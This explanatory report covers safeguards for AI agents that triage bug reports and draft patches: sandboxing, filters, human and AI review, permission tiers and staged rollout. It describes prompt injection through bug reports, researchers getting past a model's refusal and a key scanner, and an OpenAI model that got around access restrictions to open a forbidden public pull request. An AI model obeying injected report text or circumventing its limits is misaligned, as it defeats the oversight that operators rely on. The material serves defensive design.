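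Reproducing a bug and testing a patch both involve running code, so these jobs need an isolated machine. Astro's first agent runs a sample project supplied by the user, and that project could be hostile even if the written report is harmless. The machine should start clean, share no stored files with release builds, and connect only to approved sites. Khan advises against using stored build files in any workflow with production credentials, since the files save only a few minutes. Repair agents are harder to isolate than triage agents because they need compilers and other software, and GitHub acknowledges that this trades some security for usefulness. An approved site may also accept uploads, so a misled agent could send data out through it. Isolation also doesn't make the patch safe, because it doesn't stop a patch with a deliberate security hole from leaving the machine.

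For that reason, a person should approve actions with external effects, such as merging a patch, publishing a release or replying to a customer. The approval requirement has to cover every way of taking the action. Cline told Khan that its production release workflow already required a maintainer's approval, but whoever published version 2.3.0 bypassed it with the stolen credential. Reviewers can also miss a well-hidden change, and they may trust a patch more if the report behind it looks ordinary.

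### Why filters are the weakest defense

Filters are meant to remove hostile text before the agent reads it. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes one that disables certain tags, removes links to unapproved sites and strips out invisible control characters. This blocks some attacks, but an attacker can write hostile instructions in ordinary sentences, as Noma Labs did.

Honest bug reports are also full of instructions, such as to open a page, run a command or change a line of code. Suggested fixes are among the most useful things a report can contain. Filtering out every instruction would make many reports useless, and filtering out only the hostile ones would require judging the writer's intentions.

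Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter blocks 99% of hostile reports, someone who files 100 different ones has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each attempt is independent (1 − 0.99^100). If the filter also wrongly blocks 1% of honest reports, it will stop 100 of every 10,000. By contrast, an agent with no access to a publishing credential can't publish a release, however persuasive the report is.

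Using a second model to look for attacks has a similar weakness. GitHub runs such a check after the agent finishes, and it can block the agent's requested changes. But the check uses the same AI engine as the agent, with different instructions, so the wording that misled the agent may mislead it too. Microsoft researchers testing Anthropic's tool got past both the model's tendency to refuse to reveal a key and GitHub's scanner for leaked keys.

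Restricting who can start the agent is more dependable, and OpenAI's tool does this by default. But the restriction prevents automatic triage of customers' reports, and an engineer who starts the agent on a stranger's report still exposes it to the stranger's text. Microsoft also suggests telling the agent to treat everything in a report as untrusted and refuse any task except triage. This takes almost no effort and stops simple attacks, but Microsoft treats it only as a supplement to other defenses.

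## Human review of proposed fixes

An engineer who reviews an agent's patch has to confirm that the agent found the real cause of the bug, that the patch fixes it without breaking anything else, and that the change fits how the team builds its software. For example, a payments team may want a single rule in the database to block repeated payments. A patch that instead adds a check to one part of the server could work and still be the wrong change.

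Agents can attach several kinds of evidence to a patch. The table shows how far each would help a reviewer with the double charge.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A reproduction test | Two quick taps used to cause two charges and now cause one | Whether the server still charges twice if the phone resends the request ten seconds later |
| The agent's summary of the cause | Which code and which claims to check | Whether the claims are true |
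| CI results | Existing tests, such as those for refunds, still pass | Whether the patch breaks something that no test covers, such as deposits |
| The agent's step history | Which commands the agent ran and what they returned | Whether those were the right commands |

The test is the most useful of these because a reviewer can run it without trusting the agent's account. CI can run it on both the old and the new code to confirm that it failed before the patch. The reviewer still has to read the test to see what it checks.

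An agent's summary of a bug is easier to read than a test but much weaker as evidence, because a language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. The reviewer can check the summary's claims against records that the agent didn't write. For example, if a customer was charged twice because they tapped the Pay button twice, as the summary claims, the server's log should show two payment requests a fraction of a second apart. If the requests are ten seconds apart, the phone probably resent the first one, and the agent has the wrong cause.

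The step history is best for answering specific questions, such as whether the agent changed an existing test. Reading all of it may make reviewers more likely to accept a wrong patch. Google's LLM judge rejected far fewer wrong patches when given a record of the agent's whole run than when given a specification of the fix. The agent's reasoning could similarly sway human reviewers, although Google didn't test this.

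### Small patches with a failing test

*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents at Google find and fix bugs in XLA, a compiler that turns machine-learning programs into instructions for Google's TPU chips. These bugs are found by automated testing rather than reported by people. Most are silent, meaning the compiled program runs normally but produces wrong numbers.

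In one case, a program wrote a value to position 5 of a list, and the compiled version also overwrote position 261. The compiler had numbered the positions with 8-bit integers, which start again after 256 values, and the agent fixed the bug by using larger integers. A reviewer can confirm that the bug is real from the result of a test a few lines long, without first studying the compiler.

Without a size limit, the agents' patches often changed hundreds of lines across several parts of the compiler. The team now limits how many lines a patch can change and requires a test that reproduces the bug. According to Cano and colleagues, an expert can then verify in seconds that the bug is real, and either accept the patch, improve it or ask for a different design. The team prefers small patches even when a broader rewrite might eventually be better. This advice comes from the team's experience,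 not from a comparison of review times. Checking that the fix is right can take much longer than checking that the bug is real.

Before an engineer sees a patch, a separate group of agents checks it for mistakes, such as incorrect rounding. Other agents estimate how serious the bug is by adding a check to the faulty code and compiling production models to see whether any of them reach that code. The system then forwards only fixes for the most serious bugs, and only to engineers who have agreed to review them. Cano and colleagues say this preserved engineers' goodwill.

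They also had to direct the agents away from crashes, which are easy to find, because fixes for minor crashes could have taken up all the reviewers' time. In their experience, engineers who spend hours on a bug that turns out not to exist soon ignore later reports, so even a 5% rate of false alarms is too high. By comparison, among Google's patches for bugs reported by people, nearly half of those that passed the strictest filter were wrong, though the bugs were real.

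During the review, agents answer simple questions by pointing to a file and line, and make the edits that reviewers request. Questions about design go to the engineer who supervises the agents, and a maintainer must approve every change.

The agents' patches failed mainly when they broke unwritten assumptions about how parts of the compiler work together. Only the maintainers knew these assumptions, so CI could not check them. Cano and colleagues recommend turning them into automatic checks. The shop could likewise add a test that a customer can pay a deposit on a sofa and the balance later.

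### Finding a reviewer

Relying on volunteers to review fixes works only if some of them know the code. Otherwise, a company has to choose a reviewer and get that person's attention. Engineers at Meta never reviewed about a fifth of the patches that its agent published.

Sentry, which sells error-monitoring software, uses one agent to write fixes for errors in its own products and another to find reviewers. The second agent runs on a schedule, looks for new pull requests that nobody has acted on, and asks the first agent who should review each one. The first agent searches the commit history for the person who has worked most closely with the code it identified as the cause of the error. After checking that the pull request is still open, the second agent asks that person to merge or close it, leave a line of feedback and say whether the fix was a good use of the tool.

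The team at Sentry spent a couple of weeks adjusting the routine, for example to avoid sending messages at weekends. Sentry reports that engineers now act on about 21% more of the pull requests and that responses within 48 hours rose by about 13%. The number closed without a merge also rose, by about 12.5%. Sentry found that some of these duplicated other fixes and that in other cases the engineer had chosen a broader fix. These results are weak evidence because Sentry sells the agent that writes the fixes, started the routine only in mid-July, and gives no counts.

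Choosing a reviewer this way can also fail when the agent's diagnosis is wrong. If the agent blames the Pay button for the double charge, the commit history will point to someone who works on the app. She may correctly find that the button code is fine and approve the patch, while the payments engineer who would have noticed the server problem never sees it. One safeguard is to choose reviewers by risk as well as by file. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), the head of the code review company CodeRabbit recommends sending any change to payment logic to an engineer who owns that area. The company handling the double charge would have to apply this rule to the bug report as well as the patch, because the button patch doesn't touch the payment code.

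A company that uses commit history to choose reviewers may send patches to people who have changed teams, or repeatedly to the same few experts. It should limit how many patches each person receives.

### Review capacity

Even well-chosen reviewers have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests of all kinds, including bug fixes, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

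The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The next table applies the human review shares to the growth in volume, so its figures are approximate.

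| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number with no human review rose about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment.

He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a pull request for a bug fix than for a new feature. These measures are crude because they miss incomplete fixes and bugs that take months to appear.

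A Harvard working paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton covers many more companies. It uses records of more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After companies introduced coding agents, they opened 23% more pull requests, and the average time from opening one to merging it rose by 49%. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. This includes time spent waiting, so it doesn't mean that reviewers worked 49% more hours.

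The share of employees who review code rose by 14%, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. Reviewers also asked for changes nearly twice as often, up from 13% of pull requests, according to Cross (2026) in *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents*. This suggests closer scrutiny than at the company He and colleagues studied. But Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote 23% of the review comments. If the 35% rise includes those comments and agents wrote none before, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4% (0.77 × 1.35 ≈ 1.04).

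In discussing a preliminary version of the paper, Jellyfish, the company that supplied the data, wrote that pull requests were moving faster, not slower. The slowdown may therefore be recent, or it may come from agents rather than earlier code-completion tools.

Faster reviews would help such companies more than additional patches would. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that gains in writing code shrink before software reaches users because later steps still need people. It estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. If human work becomes 10% more expensive relative to AI, companies raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%, because the AI can't do most of what the people do.

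### AI reviewers

Many companies respond to the shortage by having AI review the patches too. Kerner reports that 47% of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders LeadDev surveyed in the United States and Europe said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if companies worry about agents checking their own work.

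Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested whether AI could take over code review from humans. In a "lights-off" factory, AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. They collected 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. A human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge in half of them, and someone had found it afterwards in the rest. An AI reviewer received the code and the pull request's description without being told that there was a bug. The review counted as a success if one of its first five comments described the bug, as judged by three language models.

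The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs at an average cost of $2.97 per review. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the merge and 64.2% of those that people found later. The best score with a model from five months earlier was 47.7%. Some of the misses may be flaws in the test, since the researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and considered three invalid.

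Yang and colleagues found that, other things being equal, the odds of catching a bug were about half as high (0.52 times) when the pull request was itself a bug fix. At that ratio, a reviewer that would catch 72% of bugs in other changes would catch about 57% in similar bug fixes. They suggest that reviewers concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks.

Scores were also up to 25.5% lower on 800 pull requests from a large company's private code. In the open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 22.8% in the company's code, where reviewers more often needed to know how the rest of the system worked.

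Across six leading models, the AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read code and ran it in only 8% of their steps. In one pull request for Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both stated what the condition was supposed to do. An AI reviewer that reads a repair agent's summary could make the same mistake.

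Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their test. People had caught all the bugs in one half of the test and none in the other, so the total is 50% plus half of 64.2%. The estimate holds only if human reviewers would work just as carefully with AI comments in front of them, and it excludes bugs nobody has found. The test also doesn't measure how many of the AI's comments were false alarms, which matters to reviewers who are already short of time.

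The researchers conclude that companies can skip human review only for narrow changes that would do little harm if they went wrong. For anything more serious, they recommend using AI as an additional reviewer and having a person make the final decision. Human reviewers also remain useful because they were better than the AI at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, though the AI was better at finding severe bugs.

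### Trusting the patch too much

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person examines the patch. In the LeadDev survey, 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In response to another question, 58% said they understood the purpose of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed the tests, which adds almost nothing to what CI already does.

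Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with and without AI-written reviews. The AI reviews drew the developers' attention to particular places in the code. With them, developers found a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they didn't save time or feel more confident. If the same happens with repair agents, a reviewer who reads an AI's comments on the button patch might ask for a clearer variable name without checking the server.

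*On Autopilot?* (2026) examines open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI and finds that most closed without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own any of the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The reverse was true of pull requests that people wrote without AI. Projects may be trusting polished code from contributors they don't know, or those contributors may be submitting simpler changes.

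Some of the apparent neglect of AI-written pull requests reflects who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organizations that develop AI. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, though it had been only about 50% for the same kind of contributor in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written pull requests.

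*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful with AI-written code or that the code was worse.

None of these studies directly measures how often reviewers approve an agent's wrong fix. An approval without comments can mean that the reviewer didn't look at the patch, or that she looked and it was fine. A company could measure the rate of wrong approvals by occasionally adding a patch it knows is wrong to the review queue, blocking its merge, and counting how many reviewers approve it.

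### How many merged patches are wrong

Suppose reviewers receive 100 patches, of which 35 are correct, about the share that Google's filters reached at one setting. If the reviewers accept all the correct patches and catch 80% of the 65 wrong ones, they merge 48 patches, of which 13 (27%) are wrong. If a stricter filter raises the number of correct patches to 53 out of 100, reviewers miss about 9 of the 47 wrong ones, and the share of merged patches that are wrong falls to 15%.

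In general, if q is the share of patches that are correct and c is the share of wrong patches that reviewers catch, then

share of merged patches that are wrong = (1 − q)(1 − c) / [q + (1 − q)(1 − c)]

| Wrong patches that reviewers catch | Merged patches that are wrong, if 35% are correct | Merged patches that are wrong, if 53% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 31% |
| 80% | 27% | 15% |
| 95% | 8% | 4% |

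The 80% is an assumption and may be too high. Of the confirmed bugs that Yang and colleagues collected from open-source projects, people had found about half before the merge and the rest afterwards. A patch that fails to fix its bug may be easier to notice than a bug hidden in a new feature, but an overloaded reviewer might still catch far fewer than 80%.

The calculation also assumes that the wrong patches that pass a stricter filter are no harder to recognize than those reviewers saw before. This is unlikely, because a filter mainly removes obviously wrong patches, most of which reviewers would have caught anyway. Suppose reviewers catch all 52 of the 65 wrong patches that are obvious and miss all 13 that are subtle, so the catch rate is still 80%. The table shows the effect of then adding a stricter filter. In each case, about 53% of the remaining patches are correct.

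| What the stricter filter removes | Patches to review | Correct patches merged | Wrong patches merged | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no stricter filter) | 100 | 35 | 13 | 27% |
| 34 wrong patches at random | 66 | 35 | about 6 | 15% |
| 34 obviously wrong patches | 66 | 35 | 13 | 27% |
| 45 obviously wrong patches and 12 correct ones | 43 | 23 | 13 | 36% |

If the filter removes only obviously wrong patches, it saves reviewers a third of their reading but doesn't prevent any wrong merges. If it also discards some correct patches, as Google's filters did, a larger share of the merged patches will be wrong than without the filter.

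Filters and reviewers are likely to miss the same bad patches because they often rely on the same evidence. The patch that disables the Pay button is short and tidy, passes the agent's test and matches the agent's summary, so it could pass both the LLM judge and a busy engineer's review. The reviewer is more likely to notice the mistake with evidence the filter didn't use, such as the server's payment log or a test written by a colleague who hasn't seen the patch.

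## What the agent may do without asking

A company can require a person to approve every action its agent takes, or only some of them. Approving every label would take almost as long as doing triage by hand, while an agent that released software unsupervised could harm every user of the app. The table lists seven permissions between these extremes. The conditions in the last column are suggestions, not an industry standard.

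| Permission | How people notice a mistake | How hard it is to undo | What should hold first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest labels, teams and related reports | A person reads each suggestion | Nothing to undo | The agent can't change the tracker |
| Apply labels and links | The wrong team gets the report and sends it back | Easy | Its suggestions are about as accurate as people's choices |
| Close or merge reports | Often nobody does, unless the reporter complains | Easy, once someone notices | People have reread a large random sample of the reports it would close |
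| Draft a patch when asked | The engineer who asked reads the patch | Easy | The agent works on an isolated machine and can't change the main code |
| Open patches unprompted | A reviewer reads the patch, if one has time | Easy, but it has used a reviewer's time | Filters work, and reviewers can keep up |
| Merge low-risk patches | Tests fail, or users report new bugs | Usually easy, but harder once other code depends on the patch | Reviewers accept nearly all patches of this kind unchanged |
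| Release the software | Monitoring or customers' complaints | The old version can return, but some effects remain | The team has staged releases and has practiced undoing one |

### Closing reports

Letting an agent close reports can be riskier than letting it propose patches, even though closing reports comes earlier in the table. Closing a report removes it from everyone's queue, while a proposed patch still has to wait for someone to review it.

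Suppose an agent closes 300 of a company's bug reports, and 5% of those closures are wrong. Nobody is then working on 15 real faults. If a third of the customers complain, the company still loses track of 10. Suppose the agent also proposes 100 patches, and 50 are wrong. None of these does any harm until someone merges it, and reviewers, CI and the release process can each catch it first. A wrong patch that gets past all of them can do more damage than a wrongly closed report, but the company has more chances to stop it.

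Wrongly closed bug reports can go unnoticed for years. The Brave reports that turned out to describe real defects stayed marked as invalid until researchers reread them.

GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance recommends that agents close reports or open pull requests only in response to trusted input. A stranger's report isn't trusted at first, but a maintainer can approve it. In one optional set-up, the maintainer does this by adding an emoji reaction.

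### Where companies have set the limit

In dotnet/runtime, the agent can draft a patch only when a maintainer asks. Microsoft found that when maintainers gave the agent an outsider's report on the day it arrived, they took a median of 2.7 hours to do so, and the shortest time was under two minutes.

At Abnormal AI, an email security company, adding a tag to a ticket starts an agent that looks for the cause and recommends a fix, according to the company's *AI Agents Are Absorbing the First Pass on Every Bug* (2026). If the recommendation passes review, a second tag has the agent write the fix and open a pull request. With the double-charge bug, an engineer could reject an analysis that blames only the Pay button before the agent writes any code.

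Sentry's repair agent works on errors that software records automatically. Sentry's *Autofix* explains that each project has a setting that can stop the agent after it finds the cause, plans a fix or drafts a pull request. The agent starts by itself only if an error has occurred at least 10 times, including in the last 14 days, and a model that estimates how fixable the error is gives it a high enough score. With a higher score, the agent can continue to later steps, but never past the project's limit. In several of its own projects, Sentry lets the agent open pull requests without being asked.

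These conditions help select errors worth trying to fix, but they don't measure how much harm a bad fix would do. A mistake in payment code can be expensive even when the change is easy to write. The double charge might never reach the agent, because the server accepts both payments without recording an error.

Cognition's *Introducing Auto-Triage* (2026) describes a version of Devin, the company's coding agent, that starts investigating bug reports and alerts as soon as they arrive and can open a pull request if the fix is clear. One agent watches a Slack channel, links duplicates and starts other agents to investigate. The agents share notes on past reports and on who owns which code. When someone corrects a wrong assignment, the agent updates the notes. A wrong note that nobody corrects could misdirect many later reports.

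The agent watching the channel also ignores messages that it classifies as noise, according to Cognition. This has much the same effect as closing a report, because although the message stays in the channel, nobody investigates it unless a person notices that the agent skipped it.

None of the four companies describes an agent that merges its own patches or releases software. Abnormal, Sentry and Cognition also don't report how often their agents' diagnoses are wrong, so their pages show what a company can set up but not how well it works.

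### Enforcing the limit

Forbidding an action in a prompt doesn't guarantee that an agent won't take it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI told it to post the results of a research task only to Slack, but the task's public instructions asked for a pull request. The model got around restrictions on outside access and opened one on public GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other people had already seen the idea and used it in their own work.

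The task did not involve bug reports, but a repair agent could face the same conflict if a project's contributor guide requires a pull request and the company's prompt forbids one. The incident also shows that a technical limit can fail. Earlier models had given up when the restrictions blocked them, so a company should retest its limits whenever it changes the model.

The main control on patches is a protected branch. A branch is a separate line of changes to the code, and a team can protect the main one so that nobody can merge a patch until it has passed the required tests and received the required approvals. The team can also require approval from the code owner of every file the patch changes.

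Copilot has to follow a repository's branch rules. GitHub lets it push changes only to a branch created for it, or to the branch of a pull request where someone has asked for its help. It can't approve or merge pull requests, or mark its own pull requests as ready for review. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that the person who requested a patch can't approve it. Otherwise, one engineer could request and approve a patch that no one else had seen.

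Restricted credentials can enforce the lower permissions. In an example from GitHub, a triage agent has read-only access to the repository and can add at most two labels from a list of five to a report. The Cline incident showed that the company also has to restrict the agent's tools.

A company can also limit which files a patch may change. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes software that leaves certain files out of a patch, or opens an issue for a person to review if the agent has changed a protected file. The shop should protect its payment code. It should also protect its CI settings and the file that lists code owners, because a bad change to either would weaken the checks on later patches. A limit on patch size, like the one Google's XLA team uses, keeps patches readable. Neither limit would stop the patch that disables the Pay button, because that patch is short and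 changes only the app.

Rate limits reduce the number of mistakes an agent can make before someone notices. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* gives an example in which each user can start an agent five times an hour. GitHub also allows one pull request per run by default and opens it as a draft. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* sets the same default limit for closing reports. But if every new report starts a run, the agent could still close them all, so a company also needs a daily limit.

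An action log helps a company find and reverse an agent's mistakes, though it doesn't prevent them. For each action, the log should record the report that led to it and the model and prompt in use, and the agent should not be able to edit the log. If the shop discovers that a new prompt made the agent close refund complaints, it can reopen every report closed under that prompt. A person or a program also has to examine the actions together, because steps that look harmless separately can add up to something nobody would approve. After its incident, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it for a person to inspect.

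### Staged release and rollback

A merged patch affects users only after the team releases it. In a staged release, the shop might use the new server code for 1% of orders, then 10%, then all of them. Software monitors each stage, for example by comparing the number of payments per order under the old and new code. If something gets worse, the team goes back to the old version, which is called a rollback.

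Each stage of a rollout has to include enough orders to reveal a problem. Suppose a patch wrongly refuses one payment in 1,000. In a stage of 300 orders with one payment each, the chance of seeing at least one wrong refusal is about 26% (1 − 0.999^300). With 3,000 orders, it is 95%. A few refused payments would hardly change the average, so someone would need to look at the individual refusals.

A rollback restores the code but doesn't reverse what the code has already done. If a patch makes a shop charge customers twice, rolling it back stops new double charges, but the shop still has to refund the customers. If a patch deletes old orders, the shop needs a backup to recover them. A company should therefore require human approval for changes whose effects a rollback can't reverse, even when the patch is only one line.

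Meta introduced its repair agent in stages, which controlled how many bugs the agent worked on but not how patched software reached users. Maddila and colleagues ran the agent on 10% of test failures, then 50%, then 100%. They chose the failures at random, so the results at 10% were a fair guide to the results at 100%. If engineers had chosen the first failures, they might have picked easy ones.

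In the early stages, the team also checked a random sample of patches by hand. The paper doesn't give the size of the sample or the result that would have stopped the rollout. After engineers merged a fix, software confirmed that the test passed on the main code before closing the task. A passing test is a much safer reason to close a report than an agent's reading of the text.

### Deciding on a step up

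Cognition advises customers to keep its suggested limits on cost and number of runs until they are confident in the agent, and then raise them. One way to gain that confidence is to record what the agent would have done while staff handle the reports as usual. When the two disagree, another person should reread the report without knowing which answer came from the agent, since the staff may be wrong.

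After the agent starts closing reports, staff should regularly reread a random sample of them. Counting complaints is not enough, because many customers never write back.

A small sample can't rule out a serious error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to about 5% when p is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An agent that makes no errors in 100 cases could still have a true error rate of about 3%. The table assumes that rereading a report takes five minutes.

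| Closed reports reread, with no errors found | True error rate could still be | Time to reread them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | under 2 hours |
| 100 | 3% | about 8 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 100 hours |

In the earlier cost example, dismissing a report made sense only if it had less than about a 1 in 400 chance of being critical. To show that the reports the agent closes meet this standard on average, a company would have to reread 1,200 of them and find no critical ones. A small company may not receive that many reports in a year. It could instead let the agent close only reports where a mistake would do little harm, such as complaints about spelling.

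Before allowing automatic merges, a company should track later fixes and reverts separately for each kind of change, though this makes the samples even smaller. In dotnet/runtime, removing old code had the highest merge rate of any kind of work, at 84.7%. But the agent opened only 77 such pull requests, so maintainers merged at most 65. Even if they reverted none of them, the true revert rate could be as high as 4.6%.

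Overall, the agent had 3 reverts in 535 merges, which is compatible with a true revert rate of up to about 1.4%. But this is the rate after human review, and people had added their own commits to about half of those pull requests. A company could learn more by marking the patches it would have let the agent merge, sending them through normal review, and counting how many the reviewers reject or change. It should also count later fixes, because reviewers miss some mistakes.

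The company should decide in advance which results will return the agent to a lower permission. Suppose it rereads 100 closed reports a month and accepts an error rate of 1%. If it revoked the permission after a single error, an agent with exactly that rate would lose it in 63% of months. If it waited for three errors, the same agent would lose it in only 8% of months, while one with a 5% error rate would lose it in 88%. Wrongly closing one critical report should be enough to lose the permission. The company should also return the agent to a lower permission when it changes the model or prompt, since the earlier results may no longer apply.

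OpenAI followed a similar course with its internal model. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added the monitor and then replayed a small set of past runs in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. OpenAI gives no counts, so it is hard to tell how much the safeguards improved.

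### The case for fewer approvals

By default, GitHub doesn't run a repository's automatic tests on Copilot's patches until a person approves the run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that this slows down feedback and introduces a setting that removes the step. GitHub warns that without the approval, unreviewed code could gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. A company could avoid most of this risk by running the tests on an isolated machine with no secrets and read-only access to the code, in which case the approval would add little protection.

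Approvals also take up reviewers' time. On a flight in January 2026, a Microsoft engineer used his phone to start nine pull requests in dotnet/runtime. He estimated that each needed at least 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, or roughly 5 to 9 hours for all nine, and three were still open a week later. Reviewers with a queue like this may stop reading carefully if they also have to approve every label and test run. Letting the agent apply labels and run tests without approval would leave them more time to review patches, but letting it open patches unprompted would make the queue longer.

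Delays also harm customers. If the shop double-charges ten people a day, a three-day wait for review means 30 more wrong charges. But a hasty fix that refused valid payments could affect every order, so the shop should still require approval and alert the payments team immediately. A mistake in a patch for a misspelling on a help page would do little harm and be easy to reverse. The shop could let the agent merge that kind of fix without review, and the misspelling would probably be corrected sooner.
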